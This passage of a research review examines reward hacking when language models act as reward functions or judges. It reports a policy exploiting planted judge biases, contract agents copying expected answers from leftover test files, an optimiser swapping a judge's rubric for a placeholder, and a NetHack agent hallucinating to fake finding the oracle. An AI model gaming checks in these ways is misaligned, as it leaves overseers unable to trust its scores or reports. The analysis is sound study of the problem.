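In many newer systems, an LLM judge scores written answers against a rubric. Here the agent is itself a language model, and its action is the answer it writes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

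The bias is whatever the judge systematically favours for reasons other than quality, such as length or flattery. On their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term while average true quality stays flat or falls. Noise is error with no consistent direction, so an agent can't learn to exploit it, because no behaviour reliably benefits from it.

Nobody can observe the terms separately in ordinary training, so the researchers added a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. This bonus is large, since they count a rubric score above 0.5 as a success. The feature was self-praise, a particular format, certain words or a phrase of blessing. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each bias on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

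Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations, with the total reward still rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table shows when this began and how the trained models scored on a separate benchmark for the same kind of task. Before training, the model scored 31.7 for instructions and 42.8 for health.

| Task | Added bias | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
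|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any gaming had begun. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each task, gaming began earlier when the ratio was higher. The researchers suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it accompanies, so the model soon produces it often enough for the bonus to take effect. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size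 of the bonus.

Self-praise took hundreds of steps to appear, longer than the other flaws, so a short test run would have missed it. It also did the most damage, leaving the model worse on both benchmarks than it had been before training.

No gaming appeared in the two remaining combinations, blessings in the instruction task and format in the health task. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced these features by chance and so didn't discover the bonus. The model may also have had trouble producing the format. The format bias spread slowly in the instruction task, and when the researchers asked the untrained model for that format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

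This is good evidence of what happens once a judge has a bias, but much weaker evidence of how large real judges' biases are, because the researchers built these biases in and chose their size. They also used the ordinary judge's score as a proxy for true quality, although that judge is a language model with biases of its own. The separate benchmarks reduce this problem because they show losses that don't depend on that judge's score.

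### Contract analysis, with and without the answers

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports biases that nobody planted. He ran systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the version that scored best. This isn't reinforcement learning, but repeated selection also creates optimisation pressure.

In Wahi's most striking example, agents analysing commercial contracts passed all 47 test cases in an early benchmark run. When Wahi removed their tools and cleared out their workspace, the same system passed 68.1%. The agents had been copying the expected answers from files left over from earlier tests. They exposed this by passing a faulty test case that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would do.

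This is specification gaming, but it is weak evidence against language-model judges. The judge compared the agents' answers with the expected ones and correctly found that they matched. A human marker with the same answer sheet would have passed them too. The 31.9-point gap measures the effect of leaked answers, not errors in a language model's prior, and it comes from single runs reported by one author.

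A less dramatic but more relevant result comes from another set of tests, in which a language model judged whether an agent's explanation of a legal problem agreed with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the optimising model exploited this by making the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying problems. Each test set had fewer than 20 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a change that large is unlikely to come from one or two cases.

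Wahi also gives an example of a language-model judge that identified how a piece of software handled errors but scored a serious fault as a strength. The software discarded every error without reporting it and had passwords written into its code. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for quality and praised the error handling as defensive.

### Whether the prompt is to blame

Defenders of language-model rewards can reply that many of these failures come from poor instructions. A person who had to write a reward without knowing what action 0 did would also get it wrong, so the same mistake by a model doesn't show that it lacks common sense.

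In a later experiment, Wang, Tang and colleagues wrote a complete prompt that explained all seven actions, every part of the observation and every piece of information the function could use. Automatic checks then found no invalid actions and no undocumented information in any of the functions they used for training. This clear improvement is good evidence that the earlier interface errors came from the prompt. The checks couldn't establish that every function interpreted the actions correctly, since code can use a valid number for the wrong purpose.

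With one attempt and the complete prompt, success with Haiku's rewards also rose, from 58.3% to 79.2% on the 8×8 DoorKey task and from 31.2% to 52.1% on KeyCorridor. But besides explaining the interface, the new prompt told the model to avoid rewards that accumulate and to prefer bonuses that the agent can collect only once. Whoever wrote that advice had to know about reward flooding. A designer facing an unfamiliar task may not know which warning to give, and the model's own knowledge was supposed to help in that situation.

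Some failures remained even with the warning. The table gives average success for three models with the complete prompt and one attempt, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Model | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% ± 41.8 | 52.1% ± 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% ± 28.1 | 84.2% ± 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% ± 1.6 | 62.7% ± 39.9 |

The spreads suggest that the failures were concentrated in a few bad runs. Opus 5's figures on DoorKey, for example, are consistent with nine nearly perfect runs and one with about 11% success. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost solved DoorKey but was unreliable on KeyCorridor. A good prompt and a strong model make a bad reward function less likely, but a designer who trains on a single function could still get a bad one. The researchers also had the models revise their functions based on training results, but the gains were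 uneven.

The reply is weaker for rewards that don't involve code. CLIP gave high scores to instructions with "do not" in front of them, so clearer wording won't reliably fix its mistakes. With rubric judges, the designer would have to know about a bias before writing an instruction against it, and the instruction might not work. Wahi's four successive changes to the wording of a judge's rubric included stricter definitions and specific rules for known faults. The judge's exact agreement with reference scores for 54 pieces of software began at 46.3% and never rose above that.

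Agreement rose to 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged. The judge matched the reference scores on only three more pieces of software than at the start, and another model had supplied most of those scores. The result still gives the defenders some support, because the same model with the same knowledge judged somewhat better when it had to answer in a different order.

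A better prompt also can't fix flaws in the software around the model. In one of Wahi's early tests, the optimising model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the surrounding program filled in a 3 every time. These constant 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, so the system selected the placeholder as an improvement. Better instructions also would not have removed the answer files from the contract agents' workspace or corrected the NetHack check that accepted a hallucinated oracle.

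## A sensible language-model reward that helped an agent cheat at NetHack

The NetHack check that accepted a hallucinated oracle comes from an unusual experiment, because its language-model reward was good by most measures. Klissarov and colleagues produced the reward with a method they call Motif, and it made their agents better at the game and more human in how they played.

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon of many levels while fighting monsters, collecting items and finding food. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent can't memorise a route.

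### How Motif turns preferences into a reward

To collect game messages for the language model to compare, the researchers first trained ordinary agents on the game score for a billion steps, recorded episodes during training, and drew 500,000 pairs of moments from the recordings. About 10% to 20% of NetHack's screens display a message, such as "You kill the newt!", and the language model received only these messages.

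The prompt contained instructions for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to describe its knowledge of NetHack and analyse both messages before choosing. It also included one sentence of advice to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.

After fitting a small network's scores to these preferences, the researchers adjusted the scores:

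- If a message scored below the median, the agent received nothing for it.
- Otherwise, the agent received score ÷ N³, where N is the number of times the message had appeared in that episode.

The cut-off removes some of the noise in the model's preferences. The division leaves little reward for repetition, since the agent receives an eighth of the original reward the second time a message appears and a twenty-seventh the third time. The total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward, however often the message recurs. The DoorKey agent that earned 0.02 for every step forward had no such limit.

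The division was essential because agents fell into endless loops without it. Llama 2's preferences encouraged them to interact with armour and weapons, which is standard strategy for a human player, but the agents' controls didn't allow it. The language-model reward was therefore itself flawed, and the division contained the flaw without using the model's knowledge.

### What the reward did well

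Agents trained only on the language-model reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The prompt's advice helped, but agents also performed well without it, when Llama 2 had to infer what good play looked like.

Agents trained on the score rushed down the dungeon before they were strong enough to survive its deeper levels, while those trained on the language-model reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards used their better fighting skills to go deeper, although this shortened their lives.

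The clearest improvement was in how often agents killed the pet that accompanies each player. Agents trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time, because killing it earns points and a living pet kills monsters that the agent could have killed for points. Agents trained on the language-model reward alone killed it 33.4% of the time, though the figure varied widely (± 25 percentage points). Few players would want to kill their pet, so this is good evidence that the language-model reward avoided a flaw in the task reward.

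The pet and survival results are probably better evidence of good play than the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) also trains agents on the NetHack score, but judges them mainly by a separate measure based on human games, because a higher score doesn't always mean progress towards winning.

### Finding the oracle without leaving the first level

In the oracle task, an agent receives a reward of 50 for standing near the oracle, a character who lives several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, and agents trained on the task reward alone got nowhere. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time. (Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, put the figure at 40%.)

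When Klissarov and colleagues looked at what the agent was doing, they found that it almost never went past the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. Survive, often for thousands of steps, until a yellow mold appears. This is a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and immediately eat its corpse.
3. While hallucinating, find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks.
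4. Stay alive until the monster happens to look like the oracle.

The environment's check then counted this as success.

The language-model reward plausibly explains the first half of this routine. Its highest-scoring messages included several about killing monsters and others that offered the agent a corpse to eat. Both preferences are sensible because fighting brings experience and a player who doesn't eat will starve. But an agent that lives a long time, wins its fights and eats what it kills will eventually eat a yellow mold. This link is inferred from the list of messages, and the researchers didn't test it directly.

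The restraint in the third step must have come mostly from the task reward, because the language-model reward favoured fighting. The researchers multiplied the task reward by 10 and the language-model reward by 0.1, so finding the oracle was worth 500, while a message that scored one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1 the first time it appeared. Once the agent had stumbled on a false oracle, the reward for finding it was far larger than the reward for any ordinary kill.

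### Where the flaw was

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards produce aligned behaviour when an agent optimises each one separately but misaligned behaviour when it optimises them together.

The name is slightly misleading because it implies that neither reward was flawed, when the task reward's check was already faulty. A better learning algorithm might have discovered the trick without a language model, but here the agent learned the necessary skill from the language-model reward. Using the language model only as a potential function would not have fixed the check, since that method is designed to preserve whatever policies are optimal under the task reward.

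A corrected version of the task counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still found the oracle, though less often. The language-model reward therefore helped with the intended task as well as the trick, and the original 30% is a poor measure of how often agents could find the real oracle.

The researchers learned that the original check was faulty only by looking at the agent's behaviour. The success rate alone looked like a breakthrough.

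This also complicates the results on model size. The researchers compared versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models improved agents' success at reaching the third level of the dungeon. On the oracle task, agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded much more consistently than the others, but this could partly reflect more reliable cheating.

#### When more skill leads away from a loophole

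Greater skill doesn't always lead to more gaming. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft and then trained on a reward for obtaining items. One agent learned to collect rewards through a glitch that could make an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. Another agent, whose earlier training covered only the first few minutes of human games, did not. The researchers who ran the experiment suspected that this second agent understood basic crafting better, because people reliably make simple tools in those minutes.

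The difference from NetHack seems to be how much reward the loophole earned. A fake crafting table can't make a pickaxe, so an agent that uses the glitch misses the larger rewards from better tools. In NetHack, a hallucinated oracle earns the full task reward, so an agent skilled enough to reach either oracle has no reason to prefer the real one.

### Two prompts with nearly the same meaning

Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second version of their prompt. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. Agents trained on the task reward and the reward from this prompt learned to go down the dungeon to look for the oracle, as intended.

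A reviewer who only read the prompts would probably have approved both rewards, because neither prompt mentions the oracle or hallucination and nothing in the wording indicates which one would lead to cheating. Testing both prompts on the score task wouldn't have helped either, because performance there did not differ significantly. The wording affects the model's preferences and therefore the reward, which affects what the agent practises and which solution it finds first. A reviewer would have to examine the trained agent on the task in question.

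The comparison used only one pair of prompts, so it shows that small changes in wording can have a large effect, but not how often they do. The second prompt also left the faulty check in place, so an agent trained for longer might still have learned to exploit it.

Even a simple change to a prompt can have side effects that are easy to miss. In another experiment, the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat. These agents killed 150% more monsters than agents trained without the instruction. But "Really attack the little dog?" was also among the messages that rose furthest in the reward's ranking. The original reward had discouraged attacks on the pet, and the new instruction reversed this even though it didn't mention pets.

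### Whether later work found the effect again

Later NetHack research has mostly avoided the conditions that produced the trick, or measured success in a way that can't detect it.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that removes the need to record games in advance. The language model labels messages while the agent trains, and a smaller network can learn from those labels to judge messages that the language model hasn't labelled. This helps because the language model is far too slow to label everything. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, it often labelled no more than 0.04% of the agent's observations.

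ONI's strongest version matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, where it still did well. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work had found reward hacking on the oracle task, and included the task for completeness. Because the original check still accepted a hallucinated oracle, success doesn't by itself show that an agent found the real one.

Their other results cast some doubt on how much the language model contributed. When they reran Motif with Llama 3.1, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models did not differ significantly on the oracle or score tasks. They also tested a much simpler reward, which compared the words in each message with the words in a stated goal and, like Motif, limited the value of repetition. It performed about as well as Motif and ONI on these tasks.

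Some selection among messages seems necessary, because agents made no meaningful progress on the original oracle task when Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same value. But crude selection may be enough, so an agent may not need a language model to become skilled enough to cheat. However, the simple reward produced almost identical agents whether the goal was to collect gold without killing monsters or to kill monsters without collecting gold, while ONI's agents behaved differently under the two goals.

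*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on separate language-model rewards for five skills, such as finding stairs down or trading with shopkeepers. It didn't add a task reward, which removes one of the two ingredients of misalignment by composition. It also replaced the oracle task with one that required the agent to reach the oracle's level, because a player has to pass through that level to win but doesn't have to meet the oracle. Its agents succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 2% for an agent trained with Motif specifically for this task. Success on the new task depends on the agent's location, so making a nearby monster look like the oracle wouldn't help, and these results can't show whether the agents would still have used that trick on the original task.

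Other recent studies use the game score, which doesn't depend on finding the oracle. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), for example, adopts Motif's modification that lets agents eat the food they carry, but it doesn't use the oracle task.

Dharna and colleagues conclude from the original experiment and others like it that models trained on internet-scale data don't prevent reward hacking and can "supercharge" it. The NetHack case fits, since better exploration revealed an exploit that earlier methods had missed. But they chose their examples because the results were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures occur. Their NetHack example also comes from the same 2023 experiment, which remains the main evidence that a sensible language-model reward can lead an agent to exploit someone else's mistake.

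## The case for using the model only as a potential function

Klissarov and colleagues stopped agents from farming messages by shrinking the reward for repeats, but this can change which policy is best. Under certain conditions, potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy for the task stays the best, even when the language model's ratings are badly wrong.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

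Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this guarantee in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. If the only addition to the reward for each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential, then the same policies are optimal with and without it.

To see why, add up the shaping rewards over n steps, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

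The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens at every later state, until only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) also derives the result for single actions. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action is still the best. A slightly suboptimal policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount as before.

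This is why an agent can't gain from going in circles. In the earlier DoorKey example, the potential is 0.2 without the key and 0.5 with it, and γ is 0.99. Picking up the key gives a shaping reward of 0.295 and dropping it again gives −0.302, so the round trip totals about −0.004 after discounting. An agent that repeats it forever receives a total discounted shaping reward of −0.2, the same as an agent that does anything else forever.

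Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle. Researchers in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In his simplified version, every move has a reward of −1, and a move towards the goal adds 3. Moving forward and back therefore gives a total reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this without limit. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, a move towards the goal still adds 3, but a move back subtracts 3, so the round trip gives a total of −2.

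Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the task reward, any other kind of addition may make a suboptimal policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task. This doesn't always happen. In Island Navigation, the added reward wasn't potential-based, but the optimal policy remained optimal.

A potential can help an agent learn even though it doesn't change which behavior is optimal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why for agents that learn by updating Q-values. An agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them that starts with Q-values based on the potential. The language model's rating therefore works as a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent corrects as it gains experience.

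### The recommendation

Hounwanou and colleagues use this theorem to argue that anyone who shapes rewards with a language model should either use a potential function or explain why the task needs something more general. They single out Eureka and the similar system Text2Reward, which let a model write arbitrary reward code. A bad reward function from either system can change the optimal policy, while a bad potential "can only slow learning".

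A designer usually can't check a language model's rating of every state, but the theorem makes this unnecessary if the task reward is right.

Hounwanou and colleagues give a proof and a small calculation as evidence. The calculation uses a start, a middle and an end state in a row. Going forward twice finishes the episode and gives a reward of 1 on the second step. The other action, staying, gives a reward of −0.1 and puts the agent back at the start. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going forward twice has a discounted return of 0.9. They tried four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward, and going forward remained optimal every time.

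They also ran a pilot on a 6×6 version of DoorKey, but they switched the shaping off because the language model ran on a CPU and querying it about twice per step would have taken weeks. The pilot therefore doesn't show how potential-based rewards affect a trained agent.

### How the end of an episode can break the guarantee

In the three-state example, shaping changes the value of going forward twice to

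0.9 − Φ(start) + 0.81Φ(end)

When every potential is 1, this comes to 0.71, the value Hounwanou and colleagues report. The episode ends after two steps, so 0.81 of the final potential is left. They describe this end term as vanishing, which would be correct for an endless task.

The leftover did no harm in their four tests, but a different potential shows the problem. Suppose the end state has a potential of −20 and the others have 0:

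| Policy | Task reward alone | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Go forward twice and finish | 0.9 | −15.3 |
| Stay at the start for ever | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Go forward once, return to the start, and repeat | −0.47 | −0.47 |

Finishing, which was the best policy, is now the worst, and the best is to walk to the middle and back forever. A potential of −20 is extreme, but any final potential below about −1.7 has the same effect. Hounwanou and colleagues' proposition covers any bounded potential, so this one should have been safe.

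*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the failure. Each step adds the potential of the new state, and the next step subtracts it. When the episode ends there is no next step, so the agent keeps the potential of the final state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that this matters because the agent can influence which state it ends in.

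The potentials that Hounwanou and colleagues take from a language model can't be negative, but positive potentials can still make dying more rewarding than reaching the goal. In MiniGrid's LavaGap task, stepping into lava ends the episode. Suppose the model gives a lava square next to the goal the same potential as the goal itself, 5, and γ is 0.99. An agent that dies there on its tenth step keeps 4.5 in leftover potential. An agent that reaches the goal on its fortieth step gets about 4.0, of which 0.7 is task reward and 3.3 is leftover potential. The agent gets more by dying early, even though the model never rated the lava above the goal.

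The standard fix, proposed by Marek Grześ, is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including when the agent runs out of steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that designers who learn a potential from data have to set this zero themselves, because training won't reliably produce it. A language model won't reliably produce it either, since it would naturally give a finished task its highest rating.

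According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), when the only task reward is for reaching the goal, setting the final potential to zero gives every failed episode from the same start the same return. In DoorKey, an agent that found the key and then ran out of time would get the same return as one that never moved, though it could still learn from the individual steps. The paper's method deliberately keeps the final potential, giving up the guarantee in return for faster learning.

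### When the language model changes the subgoal

Hounwanou and colleagues don't rate progress towards the whole task. Their language model first writes a plan, such as picking up the key and then opening the door, and rates each state by how close the agent is to the current subgoal g. The shaping reward is

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Both terms use the old subgoal. While the subgoal stays the same, the terms cancel as the theorem requires. When the agent completes the subgoal, the next step starts from Φ(s′, g′), where g′ is the new subgoal. This generally differs from the Φ(s′, g) that the agent has just received, and the agent keeps the difference.

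If the constant is 1 and there is no discounting, an agent holding the key scores 1 for "pick up the key" but only 0.3 for "open the door". When the plan moves on, the agent keeps the difference of 0.7 as a bonus for completing the subgoal. These bonuses could lead it to make detours, because the plans contain many unnecessary subgoals. In tests on 20 MiniGrid tasks, Qwen-2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, wrote plans with eight subgoals on average. About five of these had no counterpart in a plan written by a person, and they included instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall". The agent could receive a bonus for each one the system recognised as complete.

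An agent might also collect the same bonus repeatedly, because the system requests a new plan at intervals and whenever the agent seems stuck. Suppose an agent without the key scores 0.1 under either subgoal. Picking up the key earns 0.9, and dropping it under the new subgoal costs 0.2. If the next plan again begins with picking up the key, the agent has gained 0.7 and is back where it started. This is reward flooding again, although replanning would have to happen fairly often for these bonuses to compete with the task reward.

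The pilot couldn't have revealed any of this, because it ran without shaping and never moved past the first subgoal in any plan. It got stuck there because the model's wording didn't match the phrases the completion check accepted.

The formula is easy to correct. Hounwanou and colleagues treat the state and subgoal together as one larger state, so the first term should use the whole of the next one:

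γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

In the same example, the agent now gains 0.2 for picking up the key and loses 0.2 for dropping it. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) supports the correction with a closely related proof, in which the potential can depend on every state the agent has visited. The guarantee holds as long as the first term uses the updated history.

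However, the corrected formula can guide an agent badly. An agent standing next to the key might score 0.9 for "pick up the key". When it picks up the key, its score drops to 0.3 for the next subgoal, so it loses 0.6 for completing the first one. A designer could avoid this by also raising the potential each time the agent completes a subgoal.

### A missing discount factor

Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use a potential of this kind. A language model writes a plan, and the potential of a state is the number of the plan's subgoals that the agent has satisfied. They tested this on three small worlds, including one in which the agent collects wood and builds a ladder. They print the shaping reward as

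Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

although they trained with γ at 0.99. Without γ, this isn't a true potential difference. The discounted terms don't fully cancel, and an agent gains from satisfying subgoals early even if this delays the goal.

The omission matters more when the designer sets the final potential to zero. Suppose an agent has satisfied four subgoals and is one step from a goal worth 1. Finishing earns 1 and loses the potential of 4, for a total of −3. Under the printed formula, standing still earns 0, so the agent should never finish. Under the correct formula, standing still earns −0.04 a step, for a discounted total of −4 if the agent stays there forever. Finishing is then better by 1, as it was before shaping.

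Bhambri and colleagues give no rule for setting the final potential to zero, so their agents may not have faced this problem. If the final state keeps its potential, an agent earns nothing by waiting and gets a bonus for finishing. The agents had to satisfy the subgoals to reach the goal, so the reward as printed was probably harmless in these worlds, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The missing γ may also be an error in the text that isn't in their code.

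For DoorKey and two other simple gridworlds, they used a different formula, with potentials for pairs of states and actions:

Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous s, previous a) ÷ γ

In this version, the shaping terms cancel except for an end term, so the potential must again be zero at the end of an episode. The more familiar version for state–action pairs looks ahead to the next pair. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the shift in value then depends on the action, so the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses what to do.

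Agents learned faster with the plans in most of these worlds. The benefit was greatest on the 5×5 DoorKey grid, smaller on LavaGap and absent in an empty room. Incomplete plans didn't help when they listed single moves such as turning left. In the three worlds with subgoals, a plan with only one correct subgoal still helped, though much less than a complete one. The plans came from early models such as GPT-3.5, whose planning ability is weak evidence of how well current models plan.

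Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, state the formula more carefully, specifying that γ must be the exact discount factor the agent trains with. Their language model isn't given the agent's task and supplies only general knowledge about the environment, such as that avoiding obstacles is good. They also report faster learning in MiniGrid and Crafter, so a potential can be useful without being tailored to the goal.

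### What happens when the ratings are wrong

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, by Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko, tests the guarantee most directly. They showed pairs of images to a small vision-language model, asked which image was closer to the goal, and trained a network to fit the model's answers. They used the network's output as the potential when training simulated robot arms to open doors, press buttons and operate a kitchen.

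They state several conditions:

- The potential must be zero in every terminal state.
- The potential should stay below the reward for reaching the goal. They capped it at 0.9 for a goal reward of 1, so an agent that gives up its potential on reaching the goal still receives something positive. This helps learning and isn't part of the theorem.
- The potential may change during training. When it does, the system has to recalculate the shaping rewards for stored experience, since old and new potentials wouldn't cancel.

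Potentials that change during training need some care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that turned arbitrary rewards into such potentials. Other researchers later showed that this method could alter the optimal policy, and proposed gradually reducing the added reward to zero by the end of training.

The vision-language models made many mistakes. On four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, they chose the right image between 48% and 59% of the time. Always naming the same image would have scored 49.5%. On each of these tasks, the models chose the second image in at least 80% of their answers. They did better on the kitchen tasks, with accuracies from 60% to 75%.

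Müller and Kudenko compared two ways of using a model's preferences. One added the network's output directly to the task reward, and the other used it as a potential. The direct reward interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison, while the potential did better than the task reward alone on all five. On the two remaining tasks, where the model's answers were no better than chance, the potential helped slightly, and the direct reward produced lower returns than the task reward alone.

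In another experiment, they replaced the model with a simulated one whose accuracy they could set. Agents that received mostly wrong answers did worse at first than agents trained on the task reward alone, but they still learned to open the door, even when every answer was wrong, and eventually did better than the agents without shaping. The researchers suspect that even misguided shaping made the agents explore more.

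This is good evidence for the third position because the two methods used the same kind of preferences from the same models. But the task reward in these experiments was correct. The agent received it for having the door open or the button pressed, so it was right to preserve the policies that were optimal under it.

### Invariance also blocks correction

The theorem holds whether the advice is good or bad, so if the added reward can't make a bad policy optimal, it also can't correct a bad policy that is already optimal.

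Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing a puddle or in 14 steps by staying dry, and the task reward is 1 at the goal with no penalty for water. With γ at 0.99, the discounted return is about 0.91 for the wet route and 0.88 for the dry one. A language model gives the puddle a potential of −10 because water damages robots. The robot then receives a shaping reward of −9.9 for entering the puddle and +10 for leaving it on the next step. After discounting, the two cancel exactly, so the wet route is still better by the same margin.

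A potential function imposes no net penalty even for permanent damage, which a person would regard as a lasting loss. If the robot breaks a vase, the model might give every later state a potential of −3, because the vase stays broken. The robot loses about 3 when the vase breaks, gains 0.03 on each later step, and recovers the rest when the episode ends and the potential returns to zero.

The same limit applies to a task reward that an agent can game. In the Lego example, turning the red block over would still be the easiest way to score, however highly the model rated a proper stack. A potential function would also lose some of the best results for language-model rewards, such as Wang's agent avoiding the vase and the NetHack agents sparing their pets more often. Both improvements required a reward that changed which behaviour earned the most reward overall.

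A potential function, if applied correctly, therefore prevents the language model from adding a new flaw to what the agent is optimising. But it can't repair a flaw already in the task reward, such as NetHack's faulty oracle check, and it may help the agent find one.

Müller and Kudenko describe their method as inherently resilient to reward hacking. The method does resist hacking of the language model's ratings, but a reader could easily assume the claim also covers hacking of the task reward.

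### Whether training gets as far as the optimum

Defenders of potential functions can reply that the theorem describes optimal policies, which real agents rarely reach. Training stops when the budget runs out or the agent settles on a good enough policy. A potential function influences what the agent tries first, which has a large effect on the policy it ends up with.

The robot experiments provide evidence for this. With the task reward alone, many runs never reached the goal by chance and scored zero throughout training. Under the theorem, policies rank in the same order with and without shaping, but in practice the potential helped determine whether an agent found a good one at all. The same could happen with the puddle. An agent that starts with a low estimate for water may learn the dry route first and, if it explores little, never discover that the wet route is shorter.

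The reply is correct, but it applies equally to bad potentials. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a poor potential can slow learning arbitrarily and steer exploration away from useful parts of the environment. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a bad potential can increase training time. A designer with a fixed budget may see no practical difference between an agent that learns too slowly and one with the wrong optimal policy, since both fail the task when training ends.

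Defenders also can't rely on the guarantee and on unfinished training at the same time, because the guarantee becomes more relevant as the agent approaches the optimum, while the model's influence on the result fades. If the task reward is right, the designer wants this, since further training removes the effects of the model's mistakes. But further training also removes the effects of the model's good advice about any hazard the task reward omits. An agent that stays out of the puddle only because it hasn't explored enough may start crossing it after a longer run or with a better algorithm.

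The recommendation is therefore a good default for tasks like DoorKey, where the task reward already matches what the designer wants and the agent only needs help finding that reward. For the robot near water, the designer has to change the task by adding a real penalty. Using a language model to choose the penalty is a legitimate reason to depart from the potential form, but the model's errors can then change the optimal policy again.

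## Whether more accurate models keep pace with stronger optimisation

Optimists about language-model rewards expect the models' errors to shrink as the models improve, leaving agents less to exploit. Critics point out that agents improve too, and that a stronger agent finds errors a weaker one would have missed. For example, an agent may avoid a puddle early in training but stop avoiding it after training for longer. Both trends could be real, so the amount of specification gaming depends largely on whether the reward models or the agents improve faster.

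### Why no useful proxy is completely safe

The dispute would end if someone could build a proxy that no agent could game, however strong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a proxy would require. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ is a policy's expected return under the proxy, and J₂ is its expected return under the true reward. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

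Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone, this proxy is unhackable. A plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so the owner is no worse off even if the kitchen is left dirty.

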